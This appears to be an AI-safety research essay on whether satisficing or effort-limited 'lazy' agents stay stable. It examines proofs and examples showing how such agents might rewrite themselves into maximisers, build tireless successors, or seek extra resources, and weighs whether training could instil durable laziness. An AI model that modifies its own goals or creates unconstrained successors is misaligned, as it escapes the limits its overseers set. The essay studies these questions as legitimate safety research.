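Several readers objected that a satisficer already above its threshold has no reason to change. They were right about that case, because Armstrong's inequality shows only that the satisficer may become a maximiser. But one reader, BruceyB, found a case where a satisficer below its threshold must become one. Sally needs an expected 9 paperclips and enters a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8. If she wins, the host offers her 9, which she can refuse and receive 10 instead. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so before the toss she expects (8 + 9) ÷ 2 = 8.5, which is too few. As a maximiser she would refuse it and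 expect (8 + 10) ÷ 2 = 9. She can therefore reach her threshold only by rewriting herself as a maximiser, unless she can commit to a complete plan before the toss, and that plan would be the same as a maximiser's.

The result depends on whether the threshold applies to the expected number or to each outcome. An agent that needs an expected 9 paperclips could accept a one in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of getting 10¹⁰¹, since the expected number is 10. If it counted each outcome only up to 9, it would refuse, but it would then be maximising a bounded goal, like the agent that kept painting spare cars to be sure of one pink one. Armstrong and one of his critics eventually agreed that this second kind of satisficer is already a maximiser and that the first kind tends to become one.

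A design is *reflectively stable* if an agent with that design would not replace it with a different one, either in itself or in a successor. Satisficers are not reflectively stable. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point about laziness in *Can we just make it lazy?*, a page of their supplement. They argue that a lazy AI wouldn't mind curing its own laziness if it could do so lazily enough.

If an agent instead maximises a score that includes an effort penalty, whether it stays lazy depends on whose effort the score counts. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) prove in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences and judges the future by its current utility function. If that function subtracts all future effort, a tireless version of the agent would score badly, so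 the agent would stay lazy. If it subtracts only the present program's effort, a new version's work is not penalised.

The proof requires perfect maximisers, and Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, show that small errors can undo it. Suppose the agent earns between 0 and 1 at each step, discounts the future by γ, and accepts plans whose total value is up to ε below the best. A loss at step t shrinks by a factor of γᵗ⁻¹ when the agent looks at it from the first step, so a large loss can fit within a small tolerance if it comes late enough:

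largest expected loss at step t = ε ÷ γᵗ⁻¹, up to a maximum of 1 ÷ (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the agent could lose 0.03 by step 101, 1.5 by step 501, and everything (100) by about step 920. With γ = 0.9, it could lose everything by about step 70. This counts against the suggestion that a strong preference for immediate reward would make an agent safer.

These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every such agent would deteriorate this far. They also assume that the agent can modify itself without limit, that people don't correct it and that it faces no penalty for modifying itself. Agents that maximise perfectly but have slightly wrong beliefs or goals don't get worse over time. A lazy agent seems closer to the kind that does get worse, because it deliberately accepts plans that aren't the best.

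Some agents that don't maximise utility have no reason to start maximising it. Armstrong's example in *Agents that don't become maximisers* (2017) is an agent that must keep its expected utility between 4 and 6. It has three possible actions, worth 0, 5 and 10. The environment removes one at random and the agent chooses between the other two. It can take the 5 whenever that is available and otherwise toss a coin to choose between 0 and 10, which gives 5 on average. Becoming a maximiser would push its expected utility above the range. A satisficer lacks this protection because it has no upper limit on expected utility.

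The range keeps the agent from becoming a simple maximiser but doesn't make it mild, because an extreme plan combined with deliberate inefficiency can still average out within the range. In the discussion below the post, Armstrong conceded that the design isn't really better than a satisficer and would usually rewrite itself into something else very fast. In *not all non maximisers become maximisers*, he says that his doubly bounded satisficer, which works on the same principle, has no direct use. A quantilizer protects better, since it is unlikely to build a maximiser if people rarely do.

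The evidence about stability is almost all proofs and invented examples. Researchers could run experiments in which trained agents edit their own instructions and effort settings over many rounds, on tasks that are easier without the effort limit. These experiments would show whether agents remove the limit, keep it, or move the work elsewhere.

### Whether training could instil it

All of this assumes that the agent has the disposition its designer wanted. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that training could produce a language model that talks and acts like a lazy person and refuses when someone tempts it to build a servant. But they expect this laziness to be superficial, and not to last once developers have made the model capable enough to, say, cure cancer.

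Their main reason is that planning to push the world in some direction is simpler and more stable than planning to push it only a little and never build anything that pushes harder. They present this as a recurring lesson of research on the problem, but they don't measure how simple either kind of planning is. Neural networks tend to learn simple rules first, which would support their argument if the unrestrained rule is simpler. But a habit of stopping early can also be a simple rule, and training has produced it by accident.

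*Kimi K2.5* provides some evidence that low effort can continue outside the conditions that produced it. Its developers found that models trained under rigid token budgets often kept their reasoning short when they later had more tokens available, even on problems where more reasoning would have helped. In another experiment, a model trained to save tokens only on mathematics and programming also wrote less on tests of science and general knowledge.

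So training can make a model persistently brief, including on subjects it didn't practise. This is still a long way from making a far more capable agent turn down an easy way to create a tireless successor, because a model could reason briefly and create one anyway.

A closer test would be to train an agent to prefer low effort and to refuse to create harder-working helpers, then continue training it on much harder problems with no further low-effort training. If the refusals disappeared as the agent became more capable, that would be strong evidence for the surface-patch view. If they persisted, that would be encouraging but less conclusive, because Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction is about systems smarter than any human.

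### Whether a lazy agent could do useful work

Yudkowsky and Soares say that seriously training an agent to be lazy would involve many practice tasks that penalise it for doing too much, for trying harder than a problem requires, and for persisting when a problem takes too much effort. They think companies wouldn't pay for this because tenacious agents are more profitable.

Companies are open to limiting effort to some extent, as their many length penalties and token budgets show. But they want agents to succeed with fewer tokens, without accepting worse results. Moonshot treated it as a fault when its models' answers stayed short. Its remedy, Toggle, alternates between two kinds of training. In one, an answer over the token budget earns nothing, but only on problems the model already solves often enough. In the other, the model can use the full token limit. Toggle cut an earlier model's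 output by 25% to 30% with almost no loss of performance, while training it to use more computation when that helps. A developer who wanted low effort for safety would have kept the habit of brevity that Toggle removes.

Competition also makes it hard for one lazy agent to protect anyone. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky imagines that OpenAI builds an AI that escapes into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothers nobody. OpenAI would call this a failure and build another. People who expect laziness to emerge by itself reply that economical agents will outcompete ambitious ones. This may be true for routine tasks, but a developer who wanted a cure for cancer would probably pay for a persistent agent.

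Developers could measure how much usefulness is lost by limiting effort if they trained equally capable agents with and without a strong effort limit. They could test both on problems that take weeks, recording success, total cost and attempts to obtain extra resources. If the effort-limited agents solved nearly as many problems and sought fewer resources, companies would have a reason to use them. If they failed on the problems that customers value most, only a rule that applied to every developer would keep agents without the limit off the market.
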